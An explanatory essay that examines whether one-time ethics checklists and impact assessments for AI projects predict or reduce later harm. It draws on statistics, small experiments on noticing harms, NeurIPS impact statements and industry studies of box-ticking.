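# Do One-Time Ethics Checklists at Project Launch Predict Later Harm?

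## What launch checklists are and what it would mean for them to predict harm

A launch checklist is a list of ethics or risk questions that a team answers once, when a project starts or is released, or shortly before. Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) use these lists to catch problems such as skewed training data, leaks of personal information or a system that nobody can switch off. Some use a longer form, an impact assessment, in which the team describes the system, the people it may affect, the possible harms and the planned safeguards, and some of these forms end in a score. The answers usually inform the sign-off, in which a named person or body approves the system for use. A review is one-time if nobody reopens it when the system or its use changes. A recurring review happens again on a schedule, after a change to the system, or after an incident.

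Many organisations treat a completed checklist as clearance to launch. That makes sense only if the answers help predict which systems will later hurt people, or if answering the questions leads teams to build safer systems. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Two real checklists

Deon is a small program from the data science company DrivenData that adds an ethics checklist to a project. The earliest release on piwheels' *deon* page dates from August 2018. A data scientist types one command, and the program writes a file of 21 questions into the project's folder. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* groups the questions under data collection, data storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. Item A.1 covers whether the people in the data opted in and understood the uses they were agreeing to. Item D.2 begins "Have we tested model results for fairness with respect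 to different affected groups" and gives unequal error rates as an example of what to test. Item E.3 is about having "a way to turn off or roll back the model in production", which means withdrawing it or returning to an earlier version after people have started to rely on it.

deon produces no score and has no pass mark. DrivenData describes the items as prompts for discussion among people acting in good faith, and it encourages teams to delete items that don't apply. It is stricter about additions. Anyone who proposes a new question must supply a published case in which neglecting the point led to concrete harm. A companion page, DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world*, pairs the questions with past cases, some of which went well and some badly. The pairings are good evidence that the questions concern things that really go wrong. They are no evidence of how often a worrying answer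 precedes harm, because the contributors chose the cases after learning how they ended.

Microsoft's equivalent, the *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio et al.), covers only fairness, but in more detail. Its items are instructions rather than questions, and they cover six stages of a product's life: Envision, Define, Prototype, Build, Launch and Evolve. In the Envision stage, item 1.1.b is "Scrutinize resulting system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups", and the next item includes the option of abandoning the project if the team cannot reduce a harm. Item 5.3.a, in the Launch stage, is "Establish processes for deciding when to roll back or shut down". Item 6.1.a, in the Evolve stage, is to watch for unexpected uses and users. The introduction warns that completing the checklist does not guarantee fairness.

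Both checklists are meant to be used more than once. Microsoft's version attaches each stage to meetings that product teams already hold, from the first approval of an idea to regular reviews of a product in use, and its last item is to revisit the items from earlier stages. DrivenData recommends adding its checklist file as the first step of a project and sets no dates for returning to it, though the questions extend to monitoring a finished model. Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil, whose article for the technology publisher O'Reilly inspired deon, objected to ethical oaths partly because people take them once and forget them. They wanted teams to go over a checklist at the start of a product and again whenever they release software.

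Organisations choose to use these checklists only once, and that choice changes what the lists can do. A team that first opens Microsoft's checklist at launch has already built the system when it reaches the item on whether the system should exist at all. The items on monitoring come too early, because on launch day the team can only promise to do them.

### Forecasting harm and reducing it

Suppose a team admits on the form that it has not tested for unequal error rates, and the organisation releases the system anyway. Months later, the system is found to be rejecting qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The team's answer predicted the harm but did not prevent it. Now suppose that the question about switching a model off prompts every team in a company to build an off switch. Fewer people get hurt as a result, but the question has no predictive value, because every team answers "yes"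 and identical answers cannot separate dangerous projects from safe ones.

Whether a checklist's answers predict harm is a different question from whether completing the checklist reduces harm. The second question is causal, and answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened to the same projects without the form, which nobody can observe directly. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) calls this counterfactual prediction and treats it as a separate kind of task. Researchers confuse prediction with causation often enough that Shmueli (2011) devoted an article, *To Explain or to Predict?*, to separating them. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states that "High predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect".

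To measure prediction, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a warning. deon and Microsoft's checklist don't settle this, because neither produces a verdict. The researcher could count a project as flagged if the team answered "no" to any item, or if a reviewer judged that a serious problem remained open. Treating every "no" as a warning will catch more harmful projects but also delay more harmless ones. Scored impact assessments make the decision easier because the score supplies a cut-off.

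### What the numbers would look like

Suppose a hypothetical organisation has 1,000 projects, 50 of which would go on to cause harm. Its checklist flags 200 projects, including 30 of the harmful ones, and passes the other 800. This example assumes for now that nobody acts on the flags.

| | Later cause harm | Cause no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Passed | 20 | 780 | 800 |
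| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Five measures describe this table.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all projects that go on to cause harm | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Sensitivity | Of the projects that later cause harm, the share that the check flagged | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Specificity | Of the projects that cause no harm, the share that the check passed | 780 of 950, or 82% |
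| Positive predictive value | Of the projects that the check flagged, the share that later cause harm | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Relative risk | Harm rate among flagged projects divided by the rate among passed ones | 15% divided by 2.5%, or 6 |

The checklist in the example predicts harm better than chance, but a relative risk of 6 makes it sound more accurate than it is. Its 200 warnings include 30 harmful projects, compared with about 10 in 200 projects picked at random. The other 170 warnings are false alarms, and 20 of the 50 harmful projects passed. A pass lowers the chance of harm from 5% to 2.5%, which is useful to a manager deciding on release but far from enough to clear a project.

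Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the checklist predicts harm. The checklist sorts 810 of the 1,000 projects correctly, or 81%, but approving every project would get 95% right, because 950 of them are harmless.

The chance that a flagged project is harmful also depends on the base rate. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while the predictive values change with how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 projects were harmful, the same checklist would flag 6 of them along with about 177 harmless ones, and the positive predictive value would drop from 15% to about 3%. Teams that see roughly thirty false alarms for every correct flag may well stop taking flags seriously.

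Relative risk hides the absolute numbers. *What's the Risk* gives the example of two studies with a ratio of 2, one comparing risks of 0.2% and 0.1% and the other 90% and 45%. It also points out that researchers cannot calculate a relative risk when they fix the number of bad outcomes in advance. A study that compared the old checklists of 20 well-known AI failures and 20 uneventful projects would have this problem, because half of its sample would be failures by design and the true harm rate among flagged projects would stay unknown.

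### When a good warning looks wrong

The example so far assumes that nobody acts on the flags. In a working organisation people do, at least sometimes, and this changes the relative risk. Suppose the teams fix half of the 30 real dangers that the checklist flagged. Harm then follows in 15 of the 200 flagged projects, or 7.5%, while the rate among passed projects stays at 2.5%. The relative risk falls from 6 to 3, even though the checklist is as good at spotting danger as before.

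| Flagged dangers fixed | Harms among 200 flagged | Harms among 800 passed | Relative risk | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| 15 of 30 | 15 | 20 | 3 | 35 |
| 25 of 30 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| 30 of 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the organisation fixes 25 of the 30 dangers in flagged projects, flagged and passed projects cause harm at the same rate, and the check appears to predict nothing. If it fixes all 30, no flagged project causes harm, so an auditor who looked only at outcomes would find 200 false alarms and 20 missed cases. Yet fixing all 30 cuts the organisation's harms from 50 to 20, the best result the flags could have brought about.

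In the treatment paradox, a correct warning looks wrong afterwards because someone acted on it and prevented the harm. The term comes from medicine. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts* (Fischer, Bos and colleagues, 2025) uses it in discussing forecasts of premature birth, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a program that warns of septic shock. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and a steroid. If the patient's blood pressure then holds, the program's record shows a wrong prediction, so more effective treatment makes the program look less accurate.

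Forecasts can also help cause the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts self-cancelling forecasts, such as a forecast of readmission that leads a hospital to give extra follow-up care, with self-fulfilling ones, such as a prediction of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment. Launch checklists seem more likely to produce self-cancelling forecasts, since a flag is meant to get something fixed.

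The treatment paradox does not excuse every checklist with a poor record. A checklist that flags projects at random also has a relative risk of 1, and outcomes alone will rarely distinguish it from the successful checklist in the third row of the table. The random checklist has 50 total harms and the successful one has 25, but an organisation that sees only its own 25 cannot know that there would otherwise have been 50. A log of what each team changed after a flag would help. If a checklist has a relative risk of 1 and the log records no changes, the treatment paradox cannot be the explanation.

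There is also a ceiling on what flags can achieve. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, worked this out for hospital alerts. Let *H* be the number of harms without any alert, *T* the number of those that the alert would have flagged, and *ρ* the fraction of the original risk that remains after people respond. The expected number of harms with the alert in use is then

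*H* − (1 − *ρ*) × *T*

In the example *H* is 50 and *T* is 30. If the response halves the risk, *ρ* is 0.5 and 35 harms remain, as in the second row of the table. Even a perfect response leaves 20, because a flag cannot prevent harm in a project that never received one. (A question could still prompt a team to fix something before it writes down its answer, and that benefit would fall outside the formula.)

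The formula assumes that the response works equally well in every case. But Schuler and colleagues show that two alerts with the same sensitivity can differ widely in value if one mostly finds patients who respond to treatment and the other mostly finds patients who are past help. AI projects probably differ in a similar way. A team can easily add a missing off switch the week before launch, but if the harm comes from the product's purpose, even an accurate flag may not lead to any change.

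### Uneven scrutiny and missing records

Organisations usually look hardest at projects that already seem dangerous, so a simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed projects is misleading. For example, a company might require a form only for projects with a 10% chance of causing harm, and the form might halve that chance to 5%. If the company's other projects have a 3% chance, the reviewed projects will still cause harm more often, and the form could appear to increase harm even though it reduced it.

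Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines as the case where the reason for giving a treatment is itself associated with the outcome. *The role of 'confounding by indication'* (de Koning, Klazinga and colleagues, 2005) describes an example from a study of whether good preventive care reduces strokes. The study compared 28 stroke patients in the Rotterdam area with 58 patients who had not had a stroke. All of them had high blood pressure, and an expert panel graded their care. The panel found shortcomings for 57% of the stroke patients and 69% of the others, which made poor care look protective. The likely reason is that the stroke patients already had more risk factors, and doctors followed the guidelines more closely for such patients. Adjusting for the number of risk factors moved the odds ratio from 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 means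 no association. The adjustment could cover only the risk factors that doctors knew about, and they did not know the family history of 56% of patients. The sample was small and neither odds ratio differs reliably from 1, so the study does not establish whether good care prevents strokes, but it does show how extra attention to risky cases can make careful work look useless or harmful.

In the same study, some bad outcomes were also missing from the records. The doctors identified about 1.7 stroke patients each, but national figures had led the researchers to expect 2.5. If strokes can be missing from medical files, unfair rejections by a hiring program can certainly be missing from a company's. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020), product teams said that after launch they typically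 tracked things like user numbers, revenue and speed, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand.

Missing records distort the results most when harms are more likely to be missed in one group than in the other. Suppose the invented organisation, again with nobody acting on the flags, records only 40% of harms in both groups. The records then show 12 harmful projects among the flagged and 8 among the passed. The base rate appears to be 2%, which is far too low, but the relative risk is still 6. Now suppose that managers monitor flagged projects closely and hardly check the others, so that 80% of harms are recorded in the first group and 20% in the second. The records then show 24 and 4 harmful projects, and the relative risk rises to 24. That is four times the true figure, only because managers looked harder for harm in flagged projects.

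### Studies that could answer each question

To test whether the answers predict harm, researchers need to record them and hide them from anyone who could act on them. *The silent trial* describes a medical version of this design, in which a prediction program runs on new patients while their doctors cannot see its output. Its example is a program that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The program's AUC, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is a coin toss, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients in the silent trial. Among other things, the patients' ages and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for the changes, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. A checklist that fits past scandals could fail on new projects in the same way.

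A team cannot be blind to answers it wrote itself, so in a silent trial of a launch checklist, an outside assessor could fill in the form from the project's documents and seal it. Researchers would then follow flagged and passed projects for the same length of time, looking equally hard for harm in both. It would be hard to justify an assessor keeping quiet about a serious danger, so the trial would need a rule for breaking the seal, and each use of that rule would bring back a little of the treatment paradox. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent evaluation still lacks formal guidance, even in medicine.

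The causal question calls for a randomised trial, which *AI as an intervention* also recommends for causal questions about medical AI. Some teams would complete the checklist, others would not, and researchers would compare the total harm in the two groups. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals or units when testing a prediction program. Whole departments would be the natural choice for checklists, because colleagues talk to each other and could pass good questions to teams without the checklist. Schuler and colleagues describe a variant in which the alert runs for everyone but reaches staff in only one group. In a checklist version, assessors would fill in the form for every project and decision-makers would see half of the results. Comparing the halves would show the effect of acting on the answers, and the hidden half would also serve as a silent trial. This design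 would not measure any benefit teams get from filling in the form themselves.

The main practical difficulty is the size of the trial. Suppose a checklist reduces the share of harmful projects from 5% to 3.5%, as in the second row of the table above. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 2,800 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomises departments. Few organisations release that many AI systems, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, during which the checklist being tested may go out of date. A much smaller experiment can test an earlier step by counting how many possible harms people name with and without the form.

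## Whether filling in a form makes people notice more harms

A team has to notice a possible harm before it can report it. If the team overlooks a harm while answering a launch checklist, the project may pass even if every answer is honest. Overlooked harms therefore limit the checklist's sensitivity. Several research groups have run small experiments on noticing harms, most of them lasting a single session.

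### Documents that engineers read

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, which answer standard questions about where a dataset came from, who is in it and what it is suitable for. The 23 participants, who worked with machine learning or were studying it, all got the same fictional job. A national jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Boyd had planted several ethical problems in the materials. For example, about 71% of the 171 sample photos showed men and 89% showed white people, so a system trained on them would probably make more mistakes with everyone else.

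Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a completed datasheet, while the other 12 got only the photos and the job description. Everyone then worked for up to about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. The gap is large, but the groups were so small that chance would produce one at least this big about one time in five even if datasheets had no effect.

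The datasheet also stated some of the problems outright, including that the photos came mostly from white men and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. Even so, only four of the seven people first raised a problem while reading it. The others did so while looking at the photos or the job description. One engineer read the whole document while joking that much of it didn't matter, but said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photos, which nobody had.

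Boyd had filled in the datasheet beforehand, so the experiment tests whether reading good answers helps, but people who complete a launch checklist have to write the answers themselves. The interview after the task is closer to a checklist. Boyd started with neutral questions about each participant's plan and finished by asking directly about ethical or legal issues. Of the eight people who had not yet mentioned any, seven then did.

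This is encouraging for checklists, since most of their items are direct questions. But every participant got the direct question, so there is no comparison group. Boyd had also chosen a job with plenty of problems to find, and the sessions took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. Some participants may have noticed a problem earlier and kept quiet because they thought it was off-topic. Boyd suggests that asking could do a lot of good, but that people might eventually answer "no" out of habit if the same question appeared on a regular form.

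A code of ethics is much more general than a datasheet. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine a new job as lead developer and choose what they would do in 11 situations. About half saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. Leaving out students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

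This is limited evidence about checklists, because each situation spelled out the dilemma and offered two possible actions, which left little to notice. The comparison group had also just heard that ethics mattered to the company. In some situations, nearly everyone made the better choice without seeing the code, so it could hardly improve the results. In one about taking work home on a personal hard drive, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay late at the office instead, as did 32 of the 34 who didn't see it.

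Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars cut their pollution only during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew the story, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a specific case may influence people more than general principles do.

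### Forms that people fill in themselves

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an impact assessment form with and without stories about specific harms. They had watched data scientists at a partner organisation largely ignore its assessment templates, so they tried to recruit people who were not already enthusiastic about responsible AI (the "RAI" in the title). The 29 practitioners each filled in two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment for a project of their own. They did one section without stories. For the other, a language model wrote short stories about how the participant's own system might hurt someone.

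The researchers randomly assigned people to get either ordinary stories from a simple prompt or stories from a longer process designed to produce surprising, severe and concrete harms. In one story from the longer process, a maintenance system starts to delay repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift's only user, a disabled employee, ends up trapped inside for hours.

| | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
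|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the section without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the section with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New kinds of harm in the section with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

All figures are averages per person. The difference in new kinds of harm is too large to be due to chance. People given ordinary stories tended to skim them, and a few tried to copy them into the form. Those given vivid stories more often stopped to ask whether the same thing could happen in their own project.

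This is good evidence that vivid stories work better than ordinary ones, but it does not show whether a checklist works better than no checklist, because every participant used the same form throughout. The section without stories also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results in the second. In the first section, participants listed fewer than one and a half harms on average, and six of the 29 listed none, even though the form asked for harms and a researcher was present.

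The outcome measures have weaknesses too. Participants could ask for more stories, so some of the extra time went on reading. One person read five and spent 31 minutes on the section. Counting kinds of harm doesn't show whether the harms are likely. An automated check rated 89% of the vivid stories as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Vivid stories could lead teams to worry about unlikely harms, which would add false alarms.

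A longer form might help people notice more harms, even without stories. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) designed an impact assessment for researchers at technology companies. Over a week, fifteen research interns at one large US company answered its 16 questions about their own projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on the form, and 11 went back to it at least once.

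The interns gave the form an average of 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5 for helping them identify negative effects. One intern, who was building a tool for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm but thought of unintended consequences while filling in the form. Another, who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), found that most of the questions about impact did not apply and wrote only 147 words in total.

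The study had no comparison group, and these results rest on the interns' own opinions, which were mixed. All 15 would recommend the form to other researchers, but 8 did not agree that they would use it again themselves. Length was a common complaint. One intern would fill it in for a project if the team were going to discuss it at a meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily.

### Harms suggested by AI

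People's opinions of a form may be a poor guide to how well it works. *Privy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 practitioners assessed privacy risks in ideas for AI products. Twelve used a version of the form with a language model that helped describe the risks, and twelve used a plain template. Privacy experts rated the AI-assisted assessments significantly higher, both for the risks identified and for the planned remedies. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found their versions, and people with the plain template seem to have been fairly content with it. This is a reason to be careful with the ratings from Deng and colleagues' interns.

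A better assessment does not necessarily mean that the practitioner noticed more, because the language model supplied some of the content. At least one participant used the model's descriptions to work out which of two related privacy risks applied to the product, but others could simply accept a plausible list. Who thought of the dangers may not matter to an organisation that only wants a complete list before launch, but it matters more if the same team has to spot new problems after release.

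*RiskLens* (2026) presents a tool that recommends past AI incidents relevant to a new product. Twenty-one people familiar with AI tried it in one session. The study had no control group and relied on participants' own reports of how their thinking changed. The tool draws on a public collection of incidents, so it cannot show users a kind of harm that has never become public.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes 15 workshops that used different brainstorming methods and used AI in different ways. Five raters then scored each benefit, risk and remedy on qualities such as plausibility, novelty and severity. These scores are a better measure than a simple count because they help show whether a long list is also a good one. But the raters could judge only how plausible a harm looked in advance, and plausible harms may never happen.

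### What authors wrote when they had to

The experiments involve between 15 and 168 people each. A much larger sample comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 required every paper to include a statement about its possible good and bad effects on society. Most authors seem to have considered the question once, when the work was nearly finished, like a team with a launch checklist. They could write that the question did not apply to them, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

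Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classed 185 of them, about 10%, as opting out. The shortest was "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning and 25% among theory papers, so most theory papers included some discussion even though NeurIPS had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could skip it. The average statement was 169 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this kind of analysis.

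Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and sorted their contents by hand.

| Topic | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

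These figures cover benefits as well as harms. An author who wrote that a method protects privacy counts towards the 19%, as does one who warned that it could help with surveillance. The most common topic, efficiency, usually appeared as a technical advantage. Fewer than a quarter of the statements mentioned bias or fairness, and even fewer warned of unfair treatment.

Some authors were specific, including one group that worked through the use of their method in parole decisions. Others wrote only that a failure of their method could cause biases or failures in whatever people built on it, without explaining what sort of bias they meant. Another common pattern was a positive statement with a short warning at the end, for example that the military might use the method, as it might any reinforcement learning method. Warnings like that apply to nearly every paper, so they don't help readers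 tell which papers are more likely to lead to harm.

About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned timing, usually only to distinguish immediate from long-term effects. When authors recommended a precaution, they did not always say who should take it. These gaps are serious for a manager deciding on a release, because it is hard to act on a warning without knowing who might be harmed, when, and who is responsible for preventing it.

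The NeurIPS requirement probably led researchers to write about harm when they otherwise would not have. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier research finding that influential machine learning papers hardly ever discuss benefits or harms to society, whereas the NeurIPS statements, as a whole, did. It is less clear whether researchers noticed any new harms, since they may have written down concerns they already had. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on their statement. Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They call this a crude measure, but it is consistent with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found when they read the statements, some of which left out harms entirely.

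In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. One of its questions is "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" An author can answer that in one word. The 2020 statements at least left a public, dated record of what each group of authors expected. Neither analysis compares those expectations with what later happened, but researchers could still do so for methods that people went on to use.

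### From a noticed harm to a safer system

Experiments provide reasonable evidence that specific prompts help people name more harms, and the evidence is strongest for vivid stories. The evidence that a form alone helps is much weaker, because none of the studies below compares people who fill in a form with people who do the same work without one.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Furthest outcome measured |
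|---|---|---|
| Boyd | A completed datasheet with no datasheet | Problems named and plans described in one session |
| McNamara and colleagues | The ACM code with a general remark about ethics | Choices in invented situations |
| Nahar and colleagues | Vivid stories with ordinary ones, next to the same form | Survey answers two months later |
| Deng and colleagues | No comparison | Opinions after a week |
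| *Privy* | AI help with a plain template | Expert ratings of the assessments |

People have to notice a danger before they can fix it on purpose, so it is still worth knowing what makes them notice. But people who notice the same problem may disagree about what to do. Many of Boyd's participants wanted to change the mix of people in the photos. Some thought it should match the shops' customers, while others wanted equal numbers from each group. One engineer looked for a way to automatically darken skin in existing photos. Another considered the same idea but gave it up, partly because facial features differ too. The interns in Deng and colleagues' study also found the form less helpful with remedies than with harms, rating it 3.67 for preparing remedies.

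None of these studies measured whether a system later harmed anyone. Nahar and colleagues came closest, because their participants assessed real projects. They contacted 25 participants again two months later, and nine replied. All six who had read vivid stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or adding safety checks before training a model. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had changed nothing and the other two described only intentions. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and the survey relied on self-reports.

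## How checks turn into box-ticking

Box-ticking means completing a check so that it counts as done, without the thought or action that should go with it. For a check to make anyone safer, a team that notices a possible harm has to write it down, somebody has to decide whether it justifies delaying the release, and somebody has to make the change. Box-ticking can happen at any of these steps. A team may write "no concerns" without thinking, or describe a danger accurately in a form that nobody with any authority reads.

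### What 161 studies of industry practice found

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI products. (Wesley Deng also led the study of research interns.) Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys and workshops were the next most common methods, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore a good guide to what practitioners say about their work, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they worked differently.

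Practice has become more formal. In studies from before 2022, fairness testing mostly happened because one employee cared about it or because the company had been publicly embarrassed. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular testing procedures and specialist jobs, and some companies now have compulsory checklists and internal audits. For some employees, good documentation counts towards their performance targets.

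Adding procedure does not necessarily improve safety. In a few studies of regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement to show they cared about it, but rarely gave the job to anyone with the right expertise. According to more than 120 of the 161 papers, companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams doing this work are often badly understaffed because managers assign engineers to the product first. Many practitioners take on ethics work beyond their official role, and some burn out.

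Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025. Most of the studies cover older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and the reviewers note a gap in research on frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those companies have more money than most but release models quickly, so their checks could work better or worse than the ones in the review. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. All the reviewers had written studies of this kind and started their search from papers they already knew, which may have tilted the collection towards research like their own.

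### Questions that are hard to turn into tasks

More than 100 of the papers describe guidance as too abstract to use. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, for example, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt Microsoft's fairness checklist to their own work. One participant loved the item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply "Well, what do I do about that?" A question like this can start a useful conversation. But a manager cannot easily assign it, set a deadline for it or tell when it is finished, so the easiest response is to write that the team discussed it.

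A numerical target would be easier to assign, and some engineers wanted one, such as 80% or 85%, when ethics staff recommended software for measuring fairness. But there is often no legal or scientific standard for choosing the number. Some practitioners who spoke to Madaio and colleagues for the 2020 study behind Microsoft's checklist worried that teams would game any fixed target without making their products fairer.

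Something like this already happens with fairness toolkits, which are programs that calculate several measures of how differently a model treats different groups. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) examines how developers use them. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, many of the developers ran every measure in the toolkit without understanding what it meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The measures capture different things, so a model can easily do well on some and badly on others. A developer who works this way can truthfully answer "yes" to a checklist question about fairness testing, but a reader will learn almost nothing about the model from that answer.

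Adapting a checklist to the product helps. In the 2024 study, a manager at a data science consultancy that used deon described going through the list with the team at the start of a project, sometimes during a half-day meeting. They added items for the client's field, such as rules on patient records. If someone later questioned why the model included race or gender, the team could point to that discussion, where they had agreed they needed the information to measure unequal effects. Others in the study thought the discussion itself would teach colleagues to spot problems.

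Madaio and colleagues recount that misuse of checklists contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s. Researchers found that aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists and that airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks, and sometimes missed a critical action as a result.

Local changes can also remove an important question. In the 2024 paper, a team adapted its template to describe one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The team again left out sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. Someone outside the team should probably review deletions, especially if the team is in a hurry.

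### No time before the launch

Many of the 48 practitioners in the 2020 study, who came from 12 technology companies, described strong pressure to release products quickly. One said, "I get paid to go fast," and explained that competitors released something new every week. Checking for unfairness depended mainly on individuals who cared about it and were willing to slow their colleagues down. Some worried that speaking up would damage their careers.

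These practitioners also made the best case for checklists. One said that when a team is overloaded, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". If the check is an official step, an employee can raise a problem as part of the job rather than as a personal complaint. Several participants compared this to a "big red button" in software security, which would let anyone stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker.

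One participant had seen a checklist work for accessibility, or making products usable by disabled people. Once the company had the checklist, a single person could ask for a review and everyone understood why. Teams still released products with accessibility problems for a while, but later they started holding such products back. This is only one person's account, and accessibility is probably easier to test than fairness, but it suggests that a weak check can gain force as people get used to it.

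An official step doesn't help much if it comes too late. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology and consulting companies. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, shortly before release. By then, a change that would have been easy at the design stage could delay the launch. One interviewee said teams weren't hostile to her suggestions but would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics staff had better experiences when teams came to them while still developing the idea.

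This is a serious problem for any checklist that a team completes once, at launch. The team has to answer when an honest "no" would be most disruptive. It may also have time for only a superficial test, as practitioners reported in several recent studies in the review. Such a test lets the team answer "yes" without learning much.

Companies can save time by adding ethics questions to a review that teams already do. One participant in the 2024 study wanted to add fairness to the existing privacy review because colleagues had "review fatigue". That could make people more willing to answer, but reviewers might treat fairness as a minor part of privacy.

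### No owner and no power to stop a release

Even good checklist answers need someone to review them. Participants in the 2024 study generally expected a product manager to adapt the checklist, but many did not know who should judge whether the team had completed an item properly. One said, "we don't have a clear owner". Another wanted an adviser with relevant training to read the answers, point out what the team had missed and decide whether the work was good enough. This participant also did not know who could make the final decision to release a product, or whether that person needed seniority, expertise or both.

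Most of the ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues could recommend changes but not require them. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, including any money for replacing a flawed dataset. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if that meant getting in the way of a launch. Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion and personal contacts, but frequent reorganisations kept breaking up those contacts, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

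The same intern's team had to show that ignoring a harm would cost the company more money than restricting the product. The intern never saw evidence that strong. This standard is very hard for a warning on a launch checklist to meet, because the product is not yet in use and the harm has not happened.

Some managers may not know there is anyone to consult. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. They also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. This is a small sample, but people in these kinds of roles decide when a product is ready.

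Hiring an outside expert doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an earlier survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made at least some recommendations that the client did not carry out.

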